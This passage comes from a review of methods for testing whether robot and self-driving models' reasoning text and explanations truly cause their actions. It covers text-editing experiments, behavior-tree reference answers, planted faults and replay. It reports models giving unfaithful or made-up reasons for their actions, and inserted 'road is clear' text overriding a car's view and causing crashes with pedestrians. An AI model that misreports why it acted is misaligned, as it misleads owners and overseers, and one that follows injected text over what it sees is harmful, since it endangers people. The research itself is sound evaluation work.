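| Clear road, accelerate | +0.17 m | +0.12 m |

The text about a pedestrian made ORION plan to go farther. When the car drove the planned paths on the city street, it averaged 8.2 m/s with that text and 6.5 m/s with ORION's own text. The text from the moment of braking described a clear road with one distant car and gave "maintain speed" as the decision. Changing that text's list of objects or driving decision often didn't change the effect, but changing its generic description of the street did.

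ORION's text therefore affects its driving, but not through its meaning. Word order may matter a little, since shuffling removed about a quarter of the effect on the suburban road. The text and the path probably agree because the same images produce both. Unfamiliar images can't explain these results, because ORION's training data came from CARLA. A tester who checked only whether the path changed after an edit would have wrongly counted ORION's text as a faithful account.

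### Alpamayo: weaker agreement, but the meaning matters

Nguyen and colleagues inserted three one-sentence texts into Alpamayo 1.5 on the same city street. They measured how much the planned distance for the next two seconds changed, then let the car drive and measured how far it had traveled after 5.9 seconds. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Text inserted into Alpamayo 1.5 | Planned distance | Effect size *d* | Distance driven |
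|---|---|---|---|
| Its own text (reinsertion control) | 0.000 m | 0.00 | −0.6 m (−1.2 to 0.0) |
| Accelerate, the road is clear | +0.083 m | +0.60 | +0.2 m (−0.6 to 1.1) |
| Stop for the pedestrian in the lane | −0.346 m | −0.98 | −14.9 m (−21.9 to −7.9) |
| Stop for the stationary car in the lane | −0.391 m | −1.04 | −20.1 m (−23.0 to −17.1) |

Braking text shortened the planned path and accelerating text lengthened it, as they should if the text's meaning affects the action. The effect size, Cohen's *d*, is the average change divided by the standard deviation, so a *d* of −1 means the path shortened by one standard deviation. The suburban road gave similar results, with effect sizes of −0.97 and −0.93 for the braking texts and +0.69 for the accelerating one. On the city street, the accelerating text made no clear difference to the distance driven, perhaps because the model's own text on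 an empty road was already similar.

Alpamayo-R1 also responded in the right directions, but more weakly. The braking texts shortened its planned path by 0.043 and 0.066 meters, a sixth to an eighth as much as in Alpamayo 1.5. The changes in meters are a better comparison than the effect sizes. Alpamayo-R1's effect sizes look just as large, at −0.85 and −1.08, because Nguyen and colleagues calculated them from the average for each seed, and averages vary less than individual steps. They attribute Alpamayo 1.5's stronger response to the reinforcement learning that trained it to match its actions to its text. That is plausible, but Alpamayo 1.5 also has a stronger backbone and more training data.

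Nguyen and colleagues treat these effects as upper limits because CARLA's images were outside the Alpamayo models' training domain, but they expect the effects to have the same direction on real roads. An example in *When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) supports this expectation. Outside CARLA, Alpamayo 1.5 approached a yellow left-turn arrow and wrote that it would accelerate because the light for traffic going straight was green. When the researchers replaced this text with a correct one about stopping for the arrow, the car slowed toward a stop. The displacement error of the best of six sampled paths fell from 8.83 to 2.02 meters.

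### Text against a visible obstacle

Nguyen and colleagues also tested text that contradicted something important in the image. They put an obstacle on the simulated road and kept inserting text that described the road as clear and called for acceleration. When Alpamayo 1.5 used its own text instead, it stopped for the obstacle every time.

| Obstacle | Crashes with "road is clear" text |
|---|---|
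| Pedestrian near the curb | 4 of 4 |
| Pedestrian in the center of the lane | 3 of 4 |
| Stopped car filling the lane | 0 of 4 |

They conclude that text can override the image when the obstacle is inconspicuous but not when it dominates the view. With four runs each, the crash rate could be anywhere from 40% to 100% for the pedestrian near the curb and from 19% to 99% for the one in the center, so these runs can't show that the pedestrian's position mattered. There is better evidence for a difference between pedestrians and the car. All seven crashes occurred in the eight pedestrian runs, which would happen only about 1% of the time if the type of obstacle made no difference.

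Pedestrians and cars differ in more than how conspicuous they are, so conspicuousness may not explain that contrast. Simulated pedestrians may also be harder for Alpamayo to recognize than real ones. The crashes show that text can cause a collision with someone the car would otherwise have stopped for, but they don't show how often this would happen on a real road.

### Restoring correct reasoning

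Most text-editing tests corrupt the reasoning text and check whether behavior gets worse. But strange text can harm performance for reasons unrelated to its meaning, as the repeated word did with ORION. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) argues that, in language models, a worse answer shows that the tokens mattered, but not that the answer depended on what a particular step said. The paper proposes changing a step so that it implies a specific different answer, and counting the step as a cause only if the model then gives that answer.

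Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, built a comparable test for a robot arm. They used DeepThinkVLA, which writes reasoning text before each batch of ten movements. They replaced every object name in either the instruction or the reasoning text with another from a fixed list, so "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". They ran 600 simulated episodes in each condition.

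| Condition | Instruction | Reasoning text | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Intact | The model's own | 97.3% |
| B | Intact | The model's own, with object names swapped | 76.5% |
| C | Object names swapped | The model's own, based on the altered instruction | 11.5% |
| D | Object names swapped | Correct text, based on the intact instruction | 59.3% |

For condition D, they gave the model the correct instruction and the current image, kept the text it wrote, and discarded its movements. They then gave it the altered instruction with that correct text and let it act. The success rate was 47.8 percentage points higher than in condition C, which used the same altered instruction but incorrect text.

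This is stronger evidence than the drop from A to B. Swapping names in the reasoning text could lower success just by confusing the model, but confusion can't explain why the arm goes to the right goal when the instruction gives the wrong one. The image couldn't have supplied the goal either, because all ten tasks took place in the same scene. A habit triggered by that scene might help with one or two tasks, but the correct text raised success on all ten.

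The gain may still combine two effects, because condition D both supplies correct text and removes the wrong text found in condition C. Trinh and colleagues point out that pairing the altered instruction with no text would separate the two.

### Why ten tasks count as ten observations

The 600 episodes came from only ten tasks, and episodes of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. The simulation is deterministic, so repeating an episode adds no evidence. When Trinh and colleagues ran the same 200 episodes four times, every result was identical. Different seeds changed only where the episode started. They averaged the 60 episodes for each task and compared ten pairs of averages to find out whether the effect holds across tasks.

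They used the exact Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the ten differences by size and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. All ten were positive, so the sum was

1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55

which is the maximum. If the text made no difference, each change would be as likely to be negative as positive. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely combinations of signs, and only one has all ten positive, so p = 1/1,024, or about 0.001.

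The gain varied widely by task. On "turn on the stove", success rose from 3.3% to 90.0%, but on "put the wine bottle on the rack" it rose only from 0% to 10.0%.

Trinh and colleagues expected the reasoning text to carry nearly all the information about which object to go for, and before running condition D they predicted that success would fall only 5 to 15 points short of condition A. The actual gap was 38.0 points, which refuted their expectation by the criteria they had set in advance. The correct text recovered 56% of the success lost to the altered instruction. Without the written prediction, readers could easily have mistaken the significance test alone for proof that the text controlled the robot's action.

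The instruction's own influence and the conflict between the two texts may each explain some of the remaining gap. The editing procedure may also have contributed, because it accidentally doubled the markers around the reasoning text in conditions B and D. Trinh and colleagues ran a reinsertion control at only one moment of one task, and it changed the first movement by as much as 0.024, when the largest component of the hand's motion was 0.092. The extra markers contain no information about the goal, so they can't explain why the arm went back to the right goal, but they could have changed the size of every effect that involves B or D. Nguyen and colleagues got a much better result from their control, which didn't change Alpamayo's path.

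The drop in condition B may also understate how strongly the text can redirect the arm, because most names on the list belong to objects that weren't in the scene. Trinh and colleagues inspected five episodes where the robot was told to turn on the stove. In three, the altered text named a missing object, and the arm turned on the stove anyway. In the other two, the text named the cream cheese, which was in the scene, and the arm acted on that instead. This evidence is only suggestive, since it comes from five episodes of one task.

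Other models may divide control between the instruction and the reasoning differently. Trinh and colleagues cite an experiment in which GraspVLA, another robot model, received an instruction for one task and reasoning for another. It completed the task in the reasoning 94.2% of the time and never completed the one in the instruction. They also cite a test of the original ECoT model in which corrections based on human feedback raised success on its hardest tasks from 32% to 80%.

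### When the text has nothing to decide

Trinh and colleagues used the LIBERO-Goal tasks because the robot needs words to know which task to do. A bowl, a stove, a cabinet and a wine bottle are all in view, so the image alone isn't enough. In LIBERO's other three suites, the robot can infer more of the task from the image. An earlier set of runs measured how much swapping object names in the reasoning text reduced performance on all four suites.

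| Suite | What the words must supply | Drop in success |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The goal itself | 19.3 points |
| Spatial | Which of two identical bowls to move | 6.2 points |
| Long | Little, because the scene mostly determines the task | 4.7 points |
| Object | Which object to put in the basket | 3.2 points |

The drop on the Object suite may be small, even though the text names the object, because each of the suite's ten scenes has only one task. A model that recognizes the scene can therefore know the object without reading the text. This fits the earlier finding that X-VLA nearly always succeeded on this suite with the target object painted out. If a text edit has no effect on such tasks, the model might still use its text elsewhere.

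A correct instruction can also make the reasoning text unnecessary. Karnik and colleagues kept the instruction to DeepThinkVLA unchanged and replaced the model's reasoning text in the same 100 episodes.

| Reasoning text | Success |
|---|---|
| The model's own | 86% |
| Correct text | 89% |
| One kind of claim reversed or changed | 87% to 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| None | 91% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and the confidence intervals rule out a drop of more than about 5 points. Gripper commands differed from the original run in 19% to 27% of the edited cases, but false text had about as much effect as correct text or no text. Once one movement differs, the arm is in a new position, which could cause many of the later differences. No edit measurably changed how closely the hand approached its target.

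These results don't fully match the 20.8-point drop between conditions A and B. If the 100 episodes were spread across all four suites, swapping names would have done little harm in most of them, and the edits also differed. But the average drop across the four suites was about 8 points, which is above the range of Karnik and colleagues' intervals. The safest reading is that DeepThinkVLA's reasoning text can direct the arm when nothing else identifies the goal, but usually matters little when the instruction is correct.

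*DeepThinkVLA* (2025), the paper that introduced the model, reports that reasoning text can fail to influence the actions unless training links the two causally, and it uses reinforcement learning to create that link. The paper describes its causal analysis as functional rather than mechanistic, so it doesn't establish how the model uses its text.

Other text in the prompt can have the same effect as a clear instruction. *More Than Meets the Eye?* tried to make a driving agent use its reasoning by training it first to reason and then to plan from its own text. The agent still planned much worse without the other text in its input. A tester should therefore check what else in the input could determine the action before concluding that the reasoning has no effect.

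### Leaving the reasoning out

The simplest text edit is to have the robot act without writing any reasoning. Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) studied this with ECoT in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*. They trained one policy that always reasons, another whose training examples sometimes omitted the reasoning so that it could also act without it, and an ordinary policy trained on movements alone.

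| Policy | LIBERO-90, simulated | Bridge, real robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Always reasons | 76.6% | 77.5% |
| Trained with reasoning, run without it | 76.4% | 60.4% |
| Trained on movements alone | 67.4% | 50.5% |

On LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks, training the policy to reason improved results by about 9 points, but having it write the reasoning at test time added almost nothing. On the real robot, the policy that wrote its reasoning did 17 points better than the one that didn't. The two policies were trained slightly differently, so the missing text may not explain the whole gap. Without reasoning, the robot mostly failed by picking up the wrong object or hitting an obstacle. Text about object positions and movements could plausibly prevent these mistakes.

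Chen and colleagues suspect that the simulated tasks are too narrow. A given task nearly always has the same plan and objects, so the policy can memorize what the reasoning would contain. The extra computation from writing a longer text doesn't seem to explain the benefit of reasoning, because adding blank tokens lowered LIBERO-90 success to about 64%.

A robot can succeed without its reasoning text even if the text affects its movements when present. If the reasoning and the image both lead to the soup, replacing the reasoning with text about the butter might change the robot's actions a lot, even though removing it changes nothing. LIBERO is a poor benchmark for concluding that reasoning text has no effect, because the text can make little difference in so many of its tasks. Tests should include tasks that vary more than the training data, with at least two possible goals in view.

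Success rates can also hide small effects. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, measure how much the text changes the probability of the correct action:

c = log p(a* | o, z) − log p(a* | o, z̃)

Here a* is the correct action, *o* the observation, *z* the reasoning text and z̃ blank padding of the same length. If replacing the padding with the text raises the probability of the correct action from 0.6 to 0.9, the score c is log(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41. The score can detect an influence too small to change the final action. But because it uses the correct action, it measures whether the text helped, so a text that led the robot into a mistake would get a negative score even though it caused the action. To test faithfulness, a* should be the action the robot chose.

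### Text that steers the robot also passes on its errors

If a robot acts on its reasoning text, a false statement in that text can cause a bad action. When Lin and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with an incorrect version, the model's F1 score for navigation decisions fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. Models can also make such errors on their own. Karnik and colleagues studied scenes where Alpamayo 1.5's repeated texts contradicted each other, and a language-model judge marked 24.1% of the texts as wrong.

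Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a tradeoff between faithfulness and robustness. In their view, Alpamayo 1.5's text is faithful, so mistakes in the text carry over into its driving, while ORION is robust to errors in its text, so the text can't explain its driving. But ORION is a poor example of robustness, because the text could still make it drive badly even though the text's meaning had little influence. Text about a pedestrian made it speed up, and 150 repetitions of "depicts" cut its average speed from 6.5 to 3.5 m/s.

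In a cleaner example, Lin and colleagues had models choose an action first and write the explanation afterward, so the explanation couldn't influence the action. These models did better at driving and robot-arm tasks than models that reasoned first or didn't reason at all. Their training also differed, so the order alone may not explain the improvement. Choosing the action first also makes oversight harder, because a person can no longer correct the robot by correcting its text before it acts.

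Training can also make a model less likely to act on wrong reasoning. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) tested an agent in ALFWorld, a simulated household, by inserting a plausible argument for the worse of two actions. The original model followed the argument in 81.75% of 400 cases, and the trained one in 28.25%. The trained agent is clearly more robust, but a tester who counted only how often the action followed the inserted text would rate it as less faithful.

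However, Foutter and colleagues argue that reasoning matters most in rare situations with few human examples to learn from, such as a fallen tree across the lane. Reasoning can help there only if the action depends on it. The real robot arm results give this some support, since the policy that wrote its reasoning did much better on unfamiliar tasks such as placing an object on a raised target.

The conflict is sharpest when the edited text contradicts what the robot can see. The mediator definition requires a car to accelerate if its text describes a clear road, even with a pedestrian in front of it, and few people would want a car that did this. A tester can avoid rewarding this behavior by using two sets of edits and reporting the results separately. One set should change choices that the image leaves open, such as which of two bowls to pick up, and a faithful robot should follow those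 edits. The other set should contradict the image. For these edits, the safer response depends on the direction of the error, because stopping for an imaginary pedestrian is usually less dangerous than driving into a real one.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest detecting false statements before they reach the action decoder, or limiting how far the text can influence safety-critical decisions. For example, the text could slow a car down but never cancel braking for an obstacle the car's cameras have detected. When the limit overrides the text, the text no longer causes the action, so the car should record the override. Otherwise, someone reading "accelerate, the road is clear" after an emergency stop couldn't tell why the car braked.

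## Checking explanations given after the action

Suppose a person asks a robot why it didn't clean the bedroom, and it answers that the door was closed. Editing the text of this answer can't test whether it is true, because the answer was produced after the robot had turned back, often by a language model that had no part in the decision. (If the answer stays in the robot's input, it may affect what the robot does next.) The tester needs separate evidence of what caused the action, which can come from the program that made the decision, from a fault the tester introduced on purpose, or from running the episode again with the door open.

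### From an event log to an answer

The robot's modules, such as navigation and speech, write events to a log as they run. When somebody asks a question, a program puts the log entries that seem relevant into a prompt, and a language model turns them into an answer. *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues, 2025) adds a second language model that shortens the answer when the listener already knows part of it. Any of these stages can introduce a false reason for the robot's action.

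| Stage | How a false reason can enter |
|---|---|
| Event log | No module recorded the actual cause |
| Retrieval | The program selects entries about a different step or too short a period |
| Language model | The model fills a gap with a likely reason, or adds one to the true cause |
| Shortening | The model drops the cause and keeps a side issue |

Gebellí and colleagues prompt the language model to answer "as if you were the robot". The model uses "I" because of that instruction, so the word is not evidence that the model has access to the decision. The prompt describes the context as covering the past five minutes, which would exclude a setting someone changed an hour ago.

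*Neurosymbolic Explanation Selection in Robotics* (2026) describes a system in which a language model picks out the steps of the robot's plan that are relevant to a question. On 180 questions about six plans, the model had an F1 score of 0.91, compared with 0.02 for keyword matching. But finding the right step doesn't help if the log entry for that step omits the cause.

### What people ask robots

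In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) showed 100 people videos and written reports of robots doing housework and asked what they would want to ask the robot. The researchers sorted the 1,893 questions into 12 categories. The table shows eight of these, with ways to check the answers.

| Category | Share | Example | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
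| Details of what it did | 21.4% | What temperature did you cook the food at? | Consult the log or a video |
| Abilities | 12.6% | Can you wash the dishes for me too? | Have the robot try |
| How well the task went | 10.7% | Is it cooked enough to be safe to eat? | Inspect the result |
| Why | 9.8% | Why did you put the eggs in the fridge? | Test the cause |
| How it knew | 6.4% | How does the robot know when the food is ready to be served? | Test the cause |
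| Mental state | 6.2% | Did you enjoy the task? | Often none |
| Potential problems | 6.1% | What happens if you drop a piece of clothing? | Make it happen |
| How it decided | 5.4% | How did you pick the lunchbox items? | Test the cause |

The other four categories cover the surroundings, time, future actions and technical details, which a tester can mostly look up or wait for. About a fifth of all questions asked why the robot did something, how it knew something or how it decided. A log of events is enough to answer most of the other questions, but usually not these.

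People rated questions about potential problems as the most important for a robot to answer, at 4.01 out of 5. Why-questions ranked second to last, at 3.58. These ratings suit testers, because an answer about what would happen if the robot dropped a shirt is already a prediction they can test.

Only 28% of the why-questions mentioned an alternative, as in "Why did you throw away the milk immediately instead of asking me first?" Without one, a question can have several correct answers. If a robot is asked why it put the eggs in the fridge, it could answer that they spoil, if the alternative was the cupboard, or that the owner asked for a tidy kitchen, if the alternative was leaving them out. A tester should choose the alternative before scoring the answer.

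### Reading the reason from the program

Some robots still run on programs that people can read. One common kind is a *behavior tree*, whose branches end in conditions to check and actions to take. The robot regularly runs through the tree from left to right. A *sequence* node runs its branches in order and stops if one fails, while a *fallback* node tries its branches until one works.

In *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025) derive explanations directly from the robot's behaviour tree. Suppose the tree has a fallback node with two branches. The first is a sequence, "Is the door open?" followed by "Drive through", and the second is "Ask for help". The robot finds the door closed and asks for help. A person then asks why it didn't drive through.

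The method first turns the tree into a causal model. Each node gets a variable for whether it ran and one for its result, and action nodes also get one for the action chosen. Links between the variables follow the tree's rules, so "Drive through" runs only if the door check succeeds. The designer adds links for the surroundings, such as those that show which readings each node uses. The search then has four steps.

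1. Restore every variable to its recorded value at the moment in question.
2. List the variables that could have influenced whether "Drive through" ran.
3. Change each one in turn, recompute everything that depends on it, and keep the changes that make the robot drive through.
4. If no single change works, try pairs, then larger sets up to a limit.

Changing the door from closed to open makes the check succeed, so "Drive through" runs:

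do(door = open) ⇒ "Drive through" runs

The reference answer is that the robot didn't drive through because the door was closed, and that it would have if the door had been open. A language model's answer that the battery was low would fail the comparison, since the battery has no link to this decision. An answer that the door was locked would also fail, even though it sounds reasonable, because this tree checks only whether the door is open.

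The method can also supply thresholds. In one of Love and colleagues' examples, a robot runs a memory exercise in which a person repeats a sequence of symbols. The robot ends the exercise because it estimates the person's frustration at 0.8. If the estimate had been 0.7 or lower, it would have repeated the sequence.

*Belief-desire-intention* robots offer another source of reference answers. Their programs store goals, beliefs about the world, and plans. Each plan has a trigger and a list of conditions, and the robot adopts it when an event matches the trigger and the robot's beliefs satisfy the conditions, so the program contains the reason in a usable form. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) gives the example of a robot that is asked to put cups in the dishwasher and opens the dishwasher before it fetches the cups. One relevant condition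 is that it can't open the dishwasher while holding anything. The paper's algorithm collects such conditions from the active plan and the larger plans it belongs to. A condition on this list may not have made a difference, though, because another plan could have led to the same action. To check, the tester should change the relevant belief and run the program again, as in the behavior tree method.

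Reference answers also have limits. Love and colleagues' method assumes that the tree and its surroundings always respond the same way to the same inputs. If the designer leaves out a link, the search can't find causes that act through it, so a language model that correctly names one would be marked wrong. The program also acts on the robot's sensor readings, which can be false. If a dirty sensor reports an open door as closed, "the door was closed" correctly states what the program acted on, but the dirt caused the false reading. The tester has to decide in advance how far back an answer should trace the causes.

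### Planting a known cause

A tester who causes a failure knows what the robot's explanation should be. The tester might cover a sensor, change a rule or put a box in the robot's way, then ask the robot what went wrong. The tester should also undo the change and repeat the run, since a robot with a faulty plan might have failed anyway.

In an invented example, a robot fails to fetch coffee in 40 runs. In 20 it is plugged into its charger, which disables driving, and in the other 20 a box blocks the corridor. A *hit* is a run where the robot's explanation names the planted cause, a *miss* is a run where it doesn't, and a *false attribution* is an explanation that names an absent cause.

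| Cause | Hits when present | Misses when present | False attributions when absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charger | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Box | 7 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

Only 18 of the robot's 30 answers about charging are right, because it also cites the charger in most of the runs where the charger was unplugged. A tester who planted only the charger would miss this and report 90% success. Planting at least two causes with the same visible result exposes the error. A harmless warning in the log would make a good placebo, since a language model may cite it just because it looks like a fault.

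In *HEXAR*, Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on a TIAGo, a wheeled robot with an arm, in a studio apartment. They set up 20 situations, 18 with a fault or difficulty and two with normal behavior. They lowered time limits, placed obstacles and inserted bad plans. Each task had three versions, and each system answered three questions about each run, giving 180 answers per system. Three of the researchers scored the answers without knowing which system had produced them.

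HEXAR has a separate explainer for each part of the robot and selects one to answer each question. The HEXAR paper compares this system with a version that ran every explainer and merged the results, and with a single language model that read all the logs. It reports how often each system named the cause, how often it included something false, and how often it named the cause without including anything false. The following breakdown can be calculated from these rates, up to rounding error.

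| System | Cause named, nothing false | Cause named, something false added | Cause missed, something false given | Cause missed, nothing false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEXAR | 93% | 4% | 3% | 0% |
| All explainers merged | 67% | 25% | 7% | 1% |
| One language model | 66% | 7% | 21% | 6% |

The two alternatives were equally accurate overall but failed differently. The merged answers usually included the true cause but added a false claim. In one run, the robot correctly explained that charging had disabled its navigation, then added that its plan had wrongly skipped the kitchen. An owner who believed this would unplug the robot and then look for a planning fault that didn't exist. The single language model more often gave a false reason in place of the true one. If answers were scored only on whether they included the true cause, the merged system would get 92%, close to HEXAR's 97%.

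HEXAR's lead may be smaller on unexpected faults, because its designers chose the test situations and gave its navigation explainer a list of example failures that the logs could reveal. The 180 answers come from only 20 situations, so they are weaker evidence about new situations than answers from 180 different situations would be. A stricter test would have somebody outside the team choose the faults.

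The behavior tree study by Love and colleagues changes one variable at the start of a simulated run, finds the first point where the robot behaves differently, and uses the tree method to explain the difference. The explanations included the changed variable in all 687 random cases where behavior changed, and in all 196 such cases in the memory exercise. This result was close to guaranteed because undoing the change restores the original behavior by definition. A search that tries every change to a single variable will therefore find it if the causal model is complete. The result confirms that the program works, but it doesn't show how the method would handle a cause that nobody had modeled.

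The study also gave two language models the log and a description of the tree and its surroundings. The last column shows how many of their reasons the tree method accepted as valid.

| Model and request | Named the changed variable | Reasons that were valid |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, one reason | 6% | 4% |
| Phi-4, several reasons | 20% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B, one reason | 45% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B, several reasons | 53% | 53% |

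The last column is the fairer comparison, because the tree method returned an average of 9.7 explanations per question in this task and got credit if any of them contained the changed variable. A language model asked for one reason could give a valid one and still score zero. Even so, nearly half of DeepSeek's reasons were invalid. Phi-4, asked for one reason, cited variables that didn't exist in 188 of 190 runs, though some of these were misspellings of real names. Both models are small and old by late 2026, so these figures are a poor guide to how current models would do with the same log.

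Tools for planting faults are becoming easier to get. *Alpha* (2026) adds faults to a simulated robot arm's perception, movement or data exchange without changing its controller or prompts. The faults are meant to measure robustness, but a tester could also use them to check explanations. *Alpha* also raises the question of whether a fault would have defeated any competent controller. If so, an explanation that attributes the failure to bad planning is wrong, even if the plan was poor.

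### Replaying the episode with the named cause changed

When the tester didn't plant the cause of an action, they can turn the robot's explanation into a prediction. "I turned back because the door was closed" becomes "If the door had been open, I would have gone through." *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies this idea to text by having people read a language model's explanation and predict its answer to a related question. If the model's explanation is that Chinese is not commonly spoken in Brazil, a reader might expect it to answer "yes" when asked whether Portuguese is.

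For a robot, the tester restores the situation just before the decision and reruns it unchanged to confirm that the robot still turns back. The tester then opens the door, changes nothing else and reruns it. This resembles a scene edit, but the robot keeps acting, so the test covers the whole outcome. If an answer gives a threshold, the tester can try values on both sides of it. For example, the robot in the memory exercise should repeat the sequence when its estimate of frustration is 0.7 and end the exercise when it is 0.8.

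Replay usually needs a simulator. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) places questions such as "What if I had acted differently?" on the highest of three levels of causal reasoning, above noticing patterns and predicting the effects of an action. It describes robots that simulate what might have happened when their perception went wrong. With a physical robot, the tester can set up the room again and repeat both versions several times, as in a physical scene edit.

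A failed prediction doesn't always mean that the named cause was irrelevant. *From Concepts to Actual Causes* (Ko, 2026) gives the example of a robot driving at 1 meter per second toward a person 2 meters away. The robot has a component that brakes for people, a suppressor that blocks the braking during a task, and a drive that speeds the robot up whenever it falls below its target speed. The suppressor is on, so the robot comes within the 0.3-meter safety limit after 1.7 seconds.

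Suppose the robot says it failed to stop because the suppressor was on. Turning the suppressor off in a replay lets the robot brake, but the drive then counteracts the braking, and the speed settles at 0.5 meters per second. The robot still crosses the limit, after 3.3 seconds. The drive did nothing in the original run because it was a *backup* that took over only when the tester turned the suppressor off. If the tester also holds the drive at its original value of zero, the robot stops in time. The suppressor was therefore a cause under the definition of causation that Ko uses.

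On this definition, the robot would be right to say "I didn't stop because the suppressor was on" but wrong to say "Had the suppressor been off, I would have stopped in time." An engineer who relied on the second statement would fix the suppressor and still have a dangerous robot. I would count that statement as naming a real cause but making a false prediction, and a tester should record the two results separately.

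An explanation can also be useless even if its prediction is correct. A robot that broke a vase would not have broken it if it had been switched off, but nobody would accept being switched on as the reason. The tester should therefore ask why the robot took one action instead of a specific alternative, such as going left around the table instead of right, and replay that choice.

### What published evaluations have measured

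Much of the research on language-model explanations in robotics has measured qualities other than whether an explanation gives the cause of the robot's action. In *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite narratives from a robot's knowledge base, then measured the rewrites' length, readability and similarity in meaning to the originals. If an original had left out the cause, a rewrite that also left it out would have scored well.

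Gebellí and colleagues measured whether the level of detail suited what the listener already knew. They used synthetic events and assumed the context already contained the root cause. *Neurosymbolic Explanation Selection in Robotics* measured retrieval and the preferences of 30 people.

Wang and colleagues asked 33 people how useful they found different explanations of surprising behavior. Explanations that gave the key circumstances averaged 4.38 out of 5, while those that only described the action averaged 1.53. The participants read about imaginary scenes and had no way to check the circumstances, so an explanation that invented them might have scored just as well.

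None of these four evaluations tested whether the stated cause was the actual one. HEXAR and the behavior tree study did, and in both, language models given the full logs often produced false reasons. A system could therefore score well on readability, retrieval or usefulness and still often give false reasons.

### When the log contains no reason

A log records what its designers chose to record. If the navigation module writes "goal aborted" whether the robot is charging or lost, no language model can reliably tell the two apart from that entry. A tester can check for this by planting a cause that the log doesn't capture. The right answer is then that the robot doesn't know, and any specific reason is a guess, even if it happens to be correct. HEXAR gave an answer of this kind once. Its planner had left out a trip to the living room, and when asked why it hadn't gone there, the robot said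 it didn't have enough information. (The information existed, but the system had chosen the navigation explainer when it needed the planning one.)

Learned policies are harder to check. A VLA's log can contain images, joint positions and movement commands, but it has no entry, such as a failed door check, that gives the reason for a movement. Ko argues that current methods for examining networks mostly show which concepts a policy has learned, not which part caused a particular failure. His alternative requires a simulator that gives the same result every time and a search for backups among what could be millions of internal features. He has demonstrated it only on the toy robot described above. To find out whether such methods work on real policies, he suggests training networks with known faults and backups built in, but cautions that these faults must be as realistic as natural ones.

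Testers can still plant causes outside the network and replay episodes when they can't read the network's decisions. A covered camera or a closed door is a known cause with any kind of policy. For replay, the log should include the raw sensor data, the instruction, the random seeds and the policy version. Even a complete recording isn't enough to replay the episode with the door open, because once the robot goes through, its cameras should show a room that the recording doesn't contain.

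## Planning a full check and reading its results together

The tester should start with the checks that take the least work, because finding a contradiction in a recording can save weeks of experiments. The tester should also write the decision rule before running any edits, so that the results can't influence it.

### The order of work

1. State the claim in a form that could turn out false. "The robot explains itself faithfully" is too vague. "When the robot says an object was in its way, removing that object changes what it does" can fail.
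2. Choose episodes at random from all those where the robot made that kind of claim. The cases people remember are a biased sample.
3. Measure the noise floor by repeating each episode unedited. Record how often the action changes and how often the stated reason does.
4. Run the agreement checks. An account that clearly contradicts the movement has failed. One that contradicts only the scene stays in the study, because the robot may have acted on its mistake.
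5. Write the decision rule. It should give the number of runs, the placebo, the smallest effect that counts and the meaning of every possible result.
6. Run the edits with their controls, then apply the rule as written.

| Check | Access the tester needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Video and the robot's words | Computing time, and people to label a sample |
| Noise floor | The robot or its model, to run again | One set of repeat runs |
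| Scene edit with placebo | The same, plus control over the scene | One set of runs per version of the scene |
| Text edit with reinsertion control | Reasoning text that the tester can replace before the robot acts | The same, plus engineering time |
| Attention maps, activation patching | Internal weights | Engineering and analysis |

Someone who has only video and the robot's account can report whether the two agree, but not whether the account is faithful. A customer who owns the robot can also edit the scene, which may only require moving a kettle. Ding and colleagues' test for image models likewise needs no access to the model's internals. Text edits usually require the developer's cooperation or a model with public weights, which is how Nguyen and colleagues could edit the text of all three of their driving models. Attention maps can suggest which objects to remove, but the verdict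 doesn't depend on them.

Testing text edits in simulation takes a manageable amount of compute. Trinh and colleagues used about 140 GPU-hours for their whole study, including preliminary checks. On a physical robot, the main burden is the time people spend resetting the scene. At three minutes a run, 120 runs take six hours.

*Beyond Appearance Shifts* (2026) offers a useful template for the edits. It gives a robot three instructions for the same scene: the original, a rewording with the same meaning, and a version with a different meaning. The robot should behave alike under the first two and differently under the third. However, the paper scores the third instruction by how often the robot still completes the original task, so a robot that gets confused and fails at the task would score well. A tester should score whether the robot carries out the new instruction.

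### How many runs

With 10 trials, the 95% confidence interval around a success rate near 50% extends about 30 percentage points in each direction, according to *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark for robot policies. With 100 trials, it extends about 10 points. Distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per policy, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026).

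Testing an edit can take far fewer runs if its effect is large. If the robot makes a certain choice in 15% of placebo runs, 40 runs per condition give more than an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 45%. Detecting a rise to 25% with the same reliability would take about 250 runs per condition.

These figures assume independent runs. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark in which factory robots do one job after another without a reset, each job depends on the state left by earlier ones, so the paper recommends treating the whole run as one observation or correcting for the dependence. Similarly, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) notes that for claims about unfamiliar objects, the relevant sample size is the number of objects tested. Forty runs with one kettle, though good evidence about that kettle, are therefore weak evidence about obstacles in general.

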